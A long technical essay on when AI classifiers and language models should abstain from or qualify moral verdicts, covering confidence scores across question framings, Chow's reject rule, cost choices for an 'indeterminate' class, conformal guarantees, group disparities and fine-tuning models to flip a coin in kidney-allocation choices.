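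To illustrate those averages, suppose a model that gets 40% of questions wrong when it answers all of them instead answers only 70%. The rule based on answer probability would leave an error rate of about 32%, semantic entropy about 21%, and TruthRL about 16%. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model only to answer accurately and fitted a selector afterwards. Its average error rate was 1.5 points below TruthRL's at the same coverage, though it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. So Feng's point about better classifiers carries over to language models, but his preference for the network's own scores carries over less well, because answer probability alone predicted errors poorly.

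Zhang and colleagues' selector was a *probe*, a small model that reads a network's internal activity and predicts whether its answer is correct. Probes don't always beat entropy. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on trivia questions using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. For Llama 3.2 3B, semantic entropy scored 0.884 and the probe 0.813, but for Qwen3 4B the probe did better, with 0.888 to semantic entropy's 0.844. Combining them generally worked best, because the model sometimes gave the same wrong answer every time. Its entropy was then zero, but the probe could still give the answer a high risk score.

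*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that, in two models, a probe was better than entropy at identifying questions on which none of six answers was correct. In a third model, the two methods did equally well. But entropy was better at separating a model's uncertain errors from its confident ones.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found no evidence that a language model free to abstain uses knowledge about its own correctness beyond what confidence scores capture. After accounting for the model's confidence, a correctness probe predicted its abstentions no better than chance. But the probe itself was weak, with a peak AUROC of 0.59, so it could have missed some of that knowledge.

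None of these comparisons used moral items. A correctness probe for moral verdicts would need enough labelled items to learn to predict agreement with the labels, and it would reproduce any framing effects in those labels.

### When every frame looks confident

Abstaining when a model's confidence is low can work badly even on factual questions. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined only answers that two language models had given with at least 0.95 confidence, and about a quarter were wrong. Ranking those answers by finer differences in confidence and dropping the riskiest fifth raised accuracy by only 3.1 to 5.5 percentage points.

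On a frame-unstable item, a classifier's confidence in any single frame can be high and still be useless for deciding whether to abstain. Suppose a classifier gives "wrong" a probability of 0.9 in two frames and 0.2 in two others, where it is therefore 80% confident in "permissible". A reject rule with a cut-off of 0.75 gives a verdict in every frame, and the verdict depends on the user's wording. The mean probability of "wrong" is only 0.55, so the same rule would abstain if it used the mean.

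The variance shows how much of the doubt comes from the framing. Count "wrong" as 1 and "permissible" as 0, and let $p_f$ be the probability of "wrong" in frame $f$, $F$ the number of frames and $m$ the mean. Then

$$m(1-m) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_f (p_f-m)^2 + \frac{1}{F}\sum_f p_f(1-p_f).$$

The left side is the total variance, $0.55 \times 0.45 = 0.2475$. The first term on the right is the variance between frames, which is $0.35^2 = 0.1225$ because every frame is 0.35 away from the mean. The second term is the average variance within a frame, $(0.09 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.16)/4 = 0.125$. Just under half of the total variance therefore comes from the framing.

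An item with a probability of 0.55 in every frame has the same mean and total variance (0.2475) as the first item, but all of its variance is within frames. The classifier's probability stays close to 0.5 however the item is worded. A rule based only on the mean abstains on both items without distinguishing them. A developer who records the variance between frames and within frames separately can test the first item with people in both frames, and look for other causes of uncertainty in the second, such as missing facts or disagreement among the people who labelled similar items.

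The developer should average the probability of each verdict across the frames before taking the larger average. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) includes a score for groups of networks that instead averages each network's top probability. Applied to the four frames, that score would be 0.85, the average of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and the system would release a verdict.

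The split is exact when the developer can read the probabilities from the model. If the developer has to estimate them from repeated answers, chance alone will make the frames look different. With ten answers in each of four frames, the item at 0.55 in every frame would show a between-frame variance of about 0.019 on average. That is far below 0.1225, but enough to matter for items where framing has a small effect.

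If a model's answers to a question vary widely across framings, that is a reason for it to abstain, even if people's verdicts on the question are stable and the label "indeterminate" would be wrong.

### Confidence from rephrased prompts

Several methods already estimate a language model's uncertainty by rewording the prompt. One of them, SPUQ, changes the prompt and combines the results. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) builds on SPUQ. Its method generates paraphrases of a question, uses a small network to turn the language model's internal activity into probabilities for each answer, and pools these across the paraphrases. It then applies *conformal prediction*, which returns a set of answers sized to contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For a moral question, a set containing both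 "wrong" and "permissible" would amount to an abstention.

Xin and colleagues pool scores by taking the mean, by giving more weight to paraphrases close to the original, or by using the worst case. The choice can change the outcome. If "wrong" gets 0.9 in three frames and 0.4 in a fourth, its mean of 0.775 passes a cut-off of 0.75, but its worst case of 0.4 fails. The worst-case score suits a developer who wants a verdict to hold in every frame, but a single bad paraphrase can block a sound verdict, and so could a frame that accidentally adds evidence.

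On seven multiple-choice datasets, the small network accounted for most of the reduction in answer-set size. Pooling across paraphrases and training on them mainly made the answer sets more stable when the wording changed. For moral questions, that stability is more useful than smaller answer sets.

Ordinary paraphrases may not reveal a framing effect, though. A program asked to reword "600 people will die" will probably write "600 people will lose their lives", not "200 people will be saved". In the Reddit experiment, small edits to the wording changed far fewer verdicts than a change in point of view. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found a similar pattern outside ethics: paraphrasing left a model's probabilities largely stable, but reordering the evidence did not. A score pooled over close paraphrases could therefore be stable and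 indicate high confidence on an item whose answer changes under a different framing. The developer has to write the frames deliberately, including both descriptions of the outcome, both orders and both points of view.

The same problem affects the statistical guarantee. When users reword questions but the calibration examples keep their original wording, Xin and colleagues must also assume that rewording a reworded question produces the same range of versions as rewording the original. A paraphraser that never turns "die" into "saved" can still meet that assumption, but the guarantee then covers only rewordings like its own, not a user's question about the disease in the "saved" version.

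Agreement between frames also doesn't show that a verdict is right. *Agreement versus Softmax under Spatial Disambiguation* (2026) measured agreement between versions of a model saved at different points in training, not between frames. On ambiguous queries, the final version was wrong 35.3% of the time even when all nine others agreed with it. When the same number of answers were selected by ordinary confidence instead, 29.4% were wrong. On clear queries, agreement ranked the errors better than confidence did. Averaging probabilities is safer than counting matching verdicts, because the average falls when a model's confidence is low as well as when its verdicts are inconsistent.

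Pooling also requires more requests to the model. Collecting ten answers in each of four frames takes 40 requests for a single question. Some methods need repeated answers as well as paraphrases. *Inv-Entropy* (2025), for example, uses five responses by default. This is practical when a developer is testing a fixed set of items, but harder to justify for every question in a live chat.

### Choosing and combining the designs

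A reject rule on confidence pooled across frames is the best starting point when there are no reliable "indeterminate" labels. It can work with a model the developer can't retrain, and its output should be "no verdict" because it can't support a stronger claim. If many items have agreed verdicts, the developer can also fit a selector to the finished model. Franc and colleagues show how to do this for any classifier by predicting the loss on each answer. The evidence gives little reason to train the selector jointly with the classifier, as SelectiveNet does, unless the joint training loss also produces better verdicts. The developer can then keep the improved classifier and compare its selector with plain confidence.

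An extra class is worth the cost of labelling when users need to know that nothing settles the question, and when the developer has enough varied examples to teach it. It doesn't remove the need for a reject rule, because the classifier can be unsure whether an item is indeterminate. The two work together if the developer trains three classes, averages their probabilities across frames, and releases the top answer only when its average is above the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.7, four items might come out like this:

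| "Wrong" | "Permissible" | "Indeterminate" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | "Wrong" |
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.88 | "Indeterminate" |
| 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.06 | No verdict |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | No verdict |

A two-verdict classifier would probably assign nearly equal probability to each verdict on the second and third items. In the last row, "indeterminate" is the most probable class, but the system doesn't give it as the answer because "wrong" is nearly as likely.

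This arrangement can fail if the developer penalises an unjustified "indeterminate" less than an incorrect verdict. Suppose the penalty is 1 for giving the opposite verdict and 0.5 for confusing a verdict with "indeterminate", in either direction. On the third item, answering "wrong" has an expected penalty of $0.46 + 0.5 \times 0.06 = 0.49$, while answering "indeterminate" has one of $0.5 \times 0.94 = 0.47$. A system that minimises the expected penalty before it applies the reject rule will therefore choose "indeterminate", even though it assigns that answer a probability of only 6%. Setting the same penalty for all three kinds of mistake prevents this, as long as "no verdict" has its own, separate penalty.

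## Setting the abstention threshold

A system that withholds low-confidence verdicts needs a confidence cut-off. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 means fewer abstentions and more errors. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a mistaken verdict is compared with no verdict.

### Chow's rule

Chow's rule comes from comparing two expected costs. Let a correct answer cost $k$, an error $e$ and a rejection $r$, and let $p$ be the probability that the model's most likely verdict is right. Giving that verdict has an expected cost of $pk + (1-p)e$, while abstaining costs $r$. The verdict is therefore the cheaper choice when

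$$p > \frac{e-r}{e-k}.$$

Doubling all three costs, or adding the same amount to each, leaves this threshold unchanged, so a developer can set $k$ to 0 and $e$ to 1. The threshold is then $1-c$, where $c$ is the cost of abstaining on that scale. If $c = 0.25$, one mistaken verdict is as bad as four abstentions, and the model has to be 75% sure before it answers.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues consider only values of $c$ below 0.5. With two possible verdicts, the more likely one has a probability of at least 0.5, so abstaining would never make sense at a higher $c$. With "indeterminate" as a third class, the top probability can be as low as one-third, and abstaining can make sense for any $c$ below two-thirds.

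The cost of abstaining can also vary by question. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) states Chow's rule with a cost $c(x)$ for each input $x$, which makes the threshold $1-c(x)$. An official who has to choose between two programs today may lose more from a non-answer than a student preparing for a seminar. If $c$ is 0.4 for the official and 0.1 for the student, the model should answer the official at 60% confidence and the student only at 90%. But $c$ is the harm of abstaining divided by the harm of a wrong answer, and a wrong answer may also do more harm in the official's case. Urgency therefore lowers the threshold only if it increases the harm of abstaining by a larger factor than the harm of a wrong answer.

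### Capping errors or fixing coverage

Setting $c$ can be hard. Franc and colleagues point out that the harms from errors and rejections are sometimes measured in different units, and it is not obvious how to weigh bad moral advice against a frustrated user. A developer can avoid setting $c$ by capping the selective risk and answering as many items as the cap allows, or by fixing the coverage and making as few errors as possible. The best system still uses a threshold in both cases, but the threshold depends on the whole collection of items.

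Suppose a model's probabilities are accurate and 100 items fall into four groups.

| Probability that the verdict is right | Items | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 30 | 4.5 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 4.5 |

With $c$ at 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. The model answers the top 70 items and makes 6.5 errors, so its selective risk is 9.3%. Under a 10% cap on risk, the best system also answers each of the items at 0.70 with a probability of one in eight, which adds 2.5 answers on average and brings the risk to exactly 10%. A coverage target of 80% requires answering ten of those items, which raises the risk to 11.9%.

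So a cap of 10% limits only the average error rate, and some of the verdicts it allows have a 30% chance of being wrong because the easy items bring the average down. If the collection contained 30 more easy items at 0.99, the same cap would admit 16 of the 20 items at 0.70 instead of 2.5. A user with a hard question would then be more likely to get a verdict just because other users had asked easy ones. A stated cost doesn't have this side effect, which is a good reason to state one, even roughly.

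A fixed coverage target can also force the model to give verdicts on indeterminate moral questions. If 40 of 100 items are indeterminate and the developer requires 80% coverage, the model must give a verdict on at least 20 indeterminate items, however well it recognises them. The target makes more sense when people review the withheld items and only have time for one in five of all items.

### The costs of a mistaken "indeterminate"

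An indeterminate class adds two kinds of mistake. Let $a$ be the penalty for giving a verdict on an indeterminate item, and $b$ the penalty for answering "indeterminate" on an item that has a determinate answer. The penalty for giving the opposite verdict is still 1.

| Correct label | Output "wrong" | Output "permissible" | Output "indeterminate" | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | 0 | 1 | $b$ | $c$ |
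| "Permissible" | 1 | 0 | $b$ | $c$ |
| "Indeterminate" | $a$ | $a$ | 0 | $c$ |

The rule that Franc and colleagues derive works with any table of losses like this one, so the system abstains when every answer has an expected loss above $c$.

Suppose the model assigns an item probabilities of 0.55 for "wrong", 0.15 for "permissible" and 0.30 for "indeterminate", and $b$ is 0.4. Answering "wrong" has an expected loss of $0.15 + 0.30a$, and answering "indeterminate" has an expected loss of $0.4 \times 0.70 = 0.28$. If $a$ is 0.5, the expected loss for "wrong" is 0.30, so the model should answer "indeterminate". If $a$ is 0.4, it is 0.27, so the model should answer "wrong". Few people could say whether $a$ ought to be 0.4 or 0.5, yet the answer the user gets depends on which value the developer chose.

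Plain abstention at a flat penalty of 0.25 beats both answers, whichever value of $a$ the developer uses. It has the lowest penalty of any output for this item whenever $a$ is above a third and $b$ is above about 0.36, so the developer needs only rough estimates of $a$ and $b$.

The size of $b$ relative to $c$ matters more than its exact value. Answering "indeterminate" costs less than abstaining when

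$$p_I > 1 - \frac{c}{b},$$

where $p_I$ is the probability of "indeterminate". With $c$ at 0.25 and $b$ at 0.4, the bar is only 0.375. The model could claim that nothing settles a question while its own probabilities make it more likely than not that something does. Raising $b$ to 1 lifts the bar to 0.75. If $b$ is no higher than $c$, abstaining is never cheaper than "indeterminate", and the system has no use for "no verdict". A developer should therefore set $b$ well above $c$. A false claim of indeterminacy gives the user a reason to stop looking for an answer, and an abstention doesn't.

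### Confidence targets

Developers can express the same trade-off as points for a model in training or under test. The model gets 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a mistake, where $t$ is a chosen confidence level. If its answer has a probability $q$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $q$ is above $t$. This is Chow's rule with $t = 1-c$. Abstaining scores 1 point less than a right answer, and a mistake scores $1/(1-t)$ points less, so abstaining loses a fraction $1-t$ of what a mistake does.

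Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed telling the model $t$ and the penalty in the instructions for each question. They wanted to change how factual benchmarks are scored. Of ten popular ones they reviewed, nine marked answers simply as right or wrong and gave nothing for "I don't know", so guessing was always at least as good as admitting uncertainty. Some school examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised mistakes and told students so. The paper suggests targets such as 0.5, with a penalty of 1, and 0.9, with a penalty of 9. (It also pairs 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

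Kalai and colleagues argue for stating the target because comparisons between models are unfair without it. A cautious model does better when the penalty for errors is heavy and a bold model does better when it is light, so no model is best in general unless it never makes mistakes. If the instructions give the target, a single model can adjust and do well at every target. They accept that the chosen values may be "somewhat arbitrary". They also call the choice between correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", partly because it treats all errors as equally bad.

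To extend the scheme to an indeterminate class, a developer can convert each cost in the table into points with the formula $1 - \text{cost}/c$. At $c = 0.25$, a correct label, including "indeterminate", earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and the opposite verdict loses 3. If $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.4$, a verdict on an indeterminate item loses 1 point and a mistaken "indeterminate" loses 0.6. In the example above, "wrong" has an expected score of −0.20 and "indeterminate" has −0.12, so abstaining, which scores 0, is again best.

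A model may not follow a stated target. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an early attempt that used Kalai and colleagues' instruction and drew $t$ at random for each training question. The model's rates of refusals and made-up answers stayed about the same whatever target it was given.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure largely to the training method, which sampled several responses to each question, subtracted their average reward from each reward and divided by the standard deviation. Suppose half the responses are mistaken and half are abstentions. Their rewards are −1 and 0 at a target of 0.5, and −9 and 0 at a target of 0.9. After the division, both pairs become −1 and +1, so the heavier penalty has no effect. He and colleagues dropped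 the division and scaled down the rewards at high targets to stop the largest penalties from dominating training.

Their model with 4 billion parameters did abstain more as the target rose. Across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and factual knowledge, it abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and about 49% at a target of 0.9. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still well below the highest target. Results also varied widely between benchmarks. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, the model got under 5% right when it had to answer everything, and its accuracy fell short of the target by 38 percentage points on average. A stated target can't make a model cautious about questions where it overestimates its chance of being right.

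None of these benchmarks contained moral questions. A user could still tell a model to give a moral verdict only if it is 90% sure, but it is less clear what the model would have to be sure of.

### Error rates where no verdict is correct

Every rule so far requires a way to tell when a verdict is mistaken, but an indeterminate moral item has no correct verdict to compare with. A measured error rate therefore depends on how the developer decides to count such items.

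Suppose a model gives verdicts on 80 items. People have a stable verdict on 60 of them, and the model's verdict differs from theirs on three of those. The other 20 are labeled "indeterminate".

| Treatment of the 20 indeterminate items | Selective risk |
|---|---|
| Any verdict is acceptable ($a = 0$) | 3.75% |
| Left out of the calculation | 5% |
| Each verdict counts as half an error ($a = 0.5$) | 16.25% |
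| Each verdict counts as an error ($a = 1$) | 28.75% |

The model gives the same answers in all four rows, but a developer who has promised a selective risk below 10% can keep or break that promise by choosing a row.

The labels on the other 60 items are also a weaker standard than they look. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) argues that because annotators supply the labels in most datasets, developers can promise at most that a model performs well against the annotators' combined judgement.

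One substitute for a correct answer that seems workable is people's verdicts on items where those verdicts stay the same across frames. A developer can count a model's disagreement with them as error. This keeps framing effects out of the labels, and it catches a model that condemns something nearly everyone considers harmless. But it rewards agreement with people equally whether those people are right or wrong. Large majorities have held stable moral views that later generations rejected, and a model that anticipated the later view would have scored badly. The items are also easier than average, because people's answers are least stable on close calls. A threshold that gives a 5% error rate on these items may give a much higher one on the questions abstention is meant for.

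The other substitute is consistency. The developer sets aside some frames, computes the model's confidence without them, and counts an error whenever a released verdict changes in one of the frames set aside. This needs no human labels, so it works on items where people disagree or have no settled view. But a model that answers "wrong" to everything never changes its verdict, so it gets a perfect score. More realistically, a model that barely responds to the details of a case scores better than one that does respond to them, especially if some frames accidentally include evidence.

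A confidence score based on consistency can also look better than it is when it is tested against the same source used to build it. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in systems that translate questions into database queries. Such a system can write many queries for one question, group those that return the same result, and use the size of the largest group as its confidence. The researchers formed the groups with either a single database or a larger suite of test databases, and used the same two sources to decide which answers were correct. In all 16 comparisons, the score looked better when the same source was used for both steps. On one of the two models that human experts checked, the suite-based score had an advantage of 8.3 points under the suite's labels (on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect), but only 1.5 under the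 experts' labels. A score pooled over third-person retellings will probably look better than it is in the same way if the frames held out for testing are also third-person retellings. The held-out frames should be of a different kind, such as a change of order or a switch from "saved" to "die".

Using the two substitutes together avoids some of the faults of each. A model that gives the same verdict on every question fails the comparison with stable human verdicts, and a model that has learned people's framing effects fails on consistency. A developer can set a limit for each substitute and choose the lowest threshold that meets both limits. A verdict that passes both tests can still be mistaken, and neither limit determines the value of $a$.

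### When the probabilities are off

Chow's rule makes bad decisions when the model's probabilities are inaccurate. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested six openly available language models on eight datasets, covering tasks such as answering factual questions and picking names out of text. Average confidence was between 74% and 97%, but error rates ran from 3% to 80%, and the models were most overconfident where they made the most mistakes. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when it reports a probability just above 0.8. With $c$ at 0.2, the model answers, and its expected loss is 0.4, twice the loss from abstaining.

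Caps and coverage targets are less affected by this, because they use the probabilities only to rank the items, and the developer sets the cut-off from labelled data. A correction that preserves the ranking, such as temperature scaling, therefore has little effect on them but can make a large difference to a fixed threshold of $1-c$. A developer who has stated a cost can also avoid relying on the probabilities being accurate by trying many cut-offs on labelled items that the model hasn't trained on and keeping the one with the lowest total cost.

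A model may need a separate abstention threshold for each verdict. Sousa and Cardoso (2018) report in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* that Fumera and colleagues found Chow's rule performs poorly when probability estimates contain large errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. If a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to its verdicts, but its "wrong" verdicts are right 90% of the time and its "permissible" verdicts only 65%, a threshold of 0.8 is too strict for "wrong" and too lenient for "permissible".

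Separate thresholds also make sense when some mistakes are worse than others. Sousa and Cardoso's table of losses allows a different loss for each true class. Leaving aside the indeterminate class for now, suppose that calling a wrong act permissible has a loss of 1, calling a permissible act wrong has a loss of 0.5, and abstaining has a loss of 0.2. The model should say "permissible" when the probability of "wrong" is below 0.2, so it needs 80% confidence. It should say "wrong" when half the probability of "permissible" is below 0.2, which requires only 60%. Someone who thinks a false accusation is worse than a missed wrong would want the higher threshold for "wrong" instead.

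### What a conformal guarantee promises

A cut-off chosen on labelled items may not work as well on new ones. Conformal methods can provide a guarantee for a cut-off, as they can for a set of answers, if the new items are statistically similar to the labelled ones.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between two guarantees. The weaker one limits the share of all items that a model answers incorrectly, and the stronger one limits the share of its answers that are incorrect. If a model answers 20 of 100 items and gets 8 wrong, it meets a 10% limit of the weaker kind, because it answered only 8% of all items incorrectly. But 40% of its answers are wrong, so a user who receives a verdict needs the stronger guarantee.

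Some targets are out of reach without a lot of abstention. Let $\mu$ be the model's error rate when it answers everything, and $\alpha$ the highest error rate allowed among its answers. If it answers a share $s$ of the items, the answers contain at most $\alpha s$ of the errors, and the items it skips contain at most $1-s$. So $\mu \le \alpha s + (1-s)$, and the share it skips must satisfy

$$1-s \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

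Kotte uses this standard limit to check whether a target is feasible before calibration. A model that disagrees with the labels on 30% of moral items would have to abstain on at least 22% of all items to reduce disagreement to 10% of those it answers. This minimum assumes that the model abstains only on items where it disagrees with the labels, so the real figure would be higher.

Guarantees also require a fair number of labels. Kotte's simplest method adds a safety margin of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the observed error rate, where $n$ is the number of calibration items the model answers and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With $\delta$ at 0.1 and 300 answered items, the margin is 7.1 percentage points, so a 10% limit allows at most 8 observed errors. An exact binomial bound (Clopper–Pearson), which *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for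 Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes, would allow about 22 at a single fixed cut-off. Answers to different versions of the same item tend to be right or wrong together, so the developer should count 300 items reworded ten times each as 300 items, not 3,000, and keep all versions of an item on the same side of any split between calibration and testing.

The guarantee may also fail when the questions change. Kotte calibrated cut-offs on one dataset and applied them to another where the model's error rate was already above the target. The rate stayed above the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. Calibrating a model on trolley problems and then asking it about caring for an elderly parent would be at least as large a change.

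Bad labels weaken the guarantee even when the questions stay the same. In their database experiment, Liu and colleagues calibrated a system to return mistaken answers on at most 10% of questions, judging correctness with the single database supplied with the benchmark. Two experts who judged the answers without seeing the benchmark's labels put the rate at 20.0% for one model and 17.2% for another. Judging correctness with the stricter suite of databases didn't solve the problem. The experts found mistakes in 15–18% of the answers that the suite accepted, but in only about 36% of those it rejected, so most of its rejections were doubtful.

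Majority votes cause a related error. If 60% of the items that look a certain way are really "wrong" and 40% are "permissible", a majority vote labels them all "wrong", and the calibration treats a close call as certain. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) tested this on artificial data with known true labels and many ambiguous items. After calibration on majority-vote labels, the method's answer sets contained the true label much less often than they should have. The paper proposes drawing calibration labels at random in proportion to the annotators' opinions. For moral items, that would at least keep a 6–4 split from counting as unanimous.

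A conformal guarantee for moral verdicts can therefore be something like "at most 10% disagreement with these annotators on questions like these". This may be useful, but a developer who shortens it to "at most 10% wrong" is claiming much more than the guarantee supports.

### Unequal effects across groups

An average error rate can fall while some people's error rates stay high or rise. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested confidence thresholds on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). Average accuracy rose on all five as the models abstained more, but on CelebA, a set of photographs labelled by hair colour, accuracy in the worst-off group fell.

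On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy improved in every group, but the gap between groups widened. When the model answered half of the items instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. The worst-off groups also did worse than they would have if the same numbers of right and wrong answers had been spread across groups at random.

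Abstaining on the least confident answers raises accuracy only if those answers are wrong more often than the rest. For example, a model might answer 100 questions, 70 confidently and 30 hesitantly, and get 30 of the confident answers and 20 of the hesitant ones right. Its accuracy is 50%. If it abstains on the hesitant cases, 30 of its remaining 70 answers are right, and its accuracy falls to 43%.

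Jones and colleagues found that models made many confident mistakes in the worst-off groups because they had learned misleading shortcuts. On MultiNLI, the shortcut involved negation words such as "not". In a dataset of chest X-rays, models could use the tubes that doctors insert to treat fluid around the lungs as a sign of the fluid, and so miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. A moral classifier could similarly learn to associate "die" or "stole" with "wrong". It would then be confidently mistaken about a nurse who lets a patient die at the patient's own request, or a child who stole food, if people's stable verdict is that the act was permissible. Nobody seems to have tested this with abstention on moral items, but Elkins and Chun's results on "should not" suggest that single words can have a large effect on verdicts.

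A single threshold can keep the overall error rate within its limit while allowing a high error rate on one kind of case. If 900 answers about one kind of case have an error rate of 5% and 100 answers about another have an error rate of 40%, the overall rate is 8.5%, below a 10% limit. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* stresses that more calibration data won't fix this, because the guarantee covers only the average.

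The developer can instead set a threshold for each group, if the system can tell which group an item belongs to and each group has enough labels. But the group that already gets the worst answers then gets less help. To bring an error rate of 40% down to 10%, the model has to abstain on at least a third of that group's items. Jones and colleagues had more success by changing the training. When they used group DRO, a method that aims for similar accuracy in every group before any abstention, raising the threshold improved accuracy in every group. Group DRO requires group labels during training, and they say it isn't a complete solution.

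The meaning of equal accuracy is also unclear for moral questions. If most annotators come from one community, a model can match the labels equally well on every topic and still contradict another community's stable verdicts. Measuring the model's disagreement with each community's verdicts would reveal this, but not which community is right.

### Who should choose the costs

Setting each of the numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ requires a judgement about which harms matter. The case for a low $a$ is that a verdict on a truly indeterminate question can't recommend the worse option, because neither option is worse. Officials who must choose a program for the disease today might even benefit from a verdict. The case for a high $a$ is that such a verdict misleads the user about morality, and the model may mislead millions of users in the same direction. The value of $b$ depends on what people do when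 told that a question is indeterminate. If they then choose carelessly, a mistaken "indeterminate" can be nearly as harmful as the wrong verdict.

Kalai and colleagues say that an ideal penalty would reflect real-world harm, but that this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They instead propose stating a confidence target in the prompt, which lets whoever writes the prompt decide. That seems right for $c$, at least within limits, since an abstention mostly inconveniences the user. It works less well for the other penalties, because a wrong answer can harm someone else. Someone who asks whether it is permissible to read a partner's messages may prefer a quick "yes" to a careful answer, but a mistaken "yes" harms the partner. A company that deploys the model also has reasons to prefer few abstentions, because users like answers, or many, because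 verdicts attract complaints. It therefore makes sense for the developer to set and publish minimum values for $a$, $b$ and the penalty for a mistaken "permissible", and to let users raise the confidence target but not lower it below a floor.

The developer could also survey the public, asking how many needless abstentions would be as bad as one mistaken verdict. The answer would give $1/c$. But this is itself a moral question with more than one natural wording. "The model fails to help 4 people in order to avoid misleading one" and "the model protects one person from a mistaken verdict by asking 4 others to think for themselves" describe the same tradeoff, and people may well accept one wording and reject the other. The survey should present both wordings to the same people and report the range of values of $c$ they accept instead of a single figure.

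Given a range for a cost, the developer can compute the output for each item at both ends. For the item with probabilities of 0.55, 0.15 and 0.30, and with $b$ at 0.4 and $c$ at 0.25, any value of $a$ from 0.4 to 1 leads to abstention, so people who disagree about $a$ within that range needn't resolve the disagreement. If the output changes within the range, the answer depends on the choice of cost, and the developer should either have people review the item or default to "no verdict".

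## Training a language model to use the option

A developer can attach a reject rule to a finished language model, but only the model can produce the answer "indeterminate", and models that haven't been trained to give it rarely do. In the closest test on moral choices, *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) checked whether language models would flip a coin between two kidney patients, then trained some models on the choices people had made.

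### Coin flips before training

The untrained models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1, went through 14 pairs of patients 60 times. For each pair, they could choose either patient or "Flip a coin". The models almost never chose the coin. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still far less often than people, who chose it in about 30% of their answers (275 of 930) in McElfresh and colleagues' first survey.

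The models might have been avoiding the coin flip itself rather than indecision, so Dickerson and colleagues replaced that option with one of four reasons for not choosing: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, the two are too similar, or the model needs more information. Models rarely picked any of these, although Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash picked some reasons more often than others.

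Each model could see its earlier answers, as a person taking the survey would remember theirs. When the researchers removed that history, Gemini 1.5 Pro flipped the coin every time on two pairs that differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B did so on one such pair. Earlier verdicts in a conversation may make a model less likely to withhold the next one, so developers should also test the option in fresh conversations. With the output randomness set very high, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 flipped almost every time, but they also produced a lot of gibberish, so this is little evidence of moral hesitation.

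### Fine-tuning on human decisions

Dickerson and colleagues used the answers from McElfresh and colleagues' second survey that included the coin option. They trained on the first 30 answers from each of the 132 people (3,960 in total) and tested on the last 10 (1,320 in total). They fine-tuned four models with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They trained the models to predict the text of each person's answer from a description of the two patients. The table shows how often each system then gave the same answer as the person.

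| System | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 40.91% | 57.35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.91% | 59.39% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 45.23% | 65.83% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41.36% | 56.39% |
| Small neural network | – | 66.56% |
| Decision tree | – | 64.40% |

The last two systems learned only from this survey. Qwen and the small network differed by about 10 test answers, which chance could easily explain, so what Qwen had already learned about medicine and ethics gave it no visible advantage in predicting these choices. Size didn't help much either, since the largest model ranked last.

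None of the four models flipped a coin before training, but all did so fairly often afterwards. More than 60% of their flips were on choices where the person had picked a patient, and they failed to flip in more than 75% of the cases where people did. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes models more indecisive without teaching them when indecision is appropriate.

### How many missed flips were avoidable

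That conclusion depends on how well we can predict when people will choose to flip a coin. If people rarely flip, or if different people flip on different pairs, even an excellent predictor will miss most of the flips.

The accuracies give a rough idea of how often people flipped. Because the untrained models never flipped, they were wrong every time a person did. In a version of the survey without the coin, the same models agreed with people 54–58% of the time. If they agreed equally often with the people who chose a patient when the coin was available, the human flip rate is

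$$h = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the coin option}}{\text{accuracy without it}}.$$

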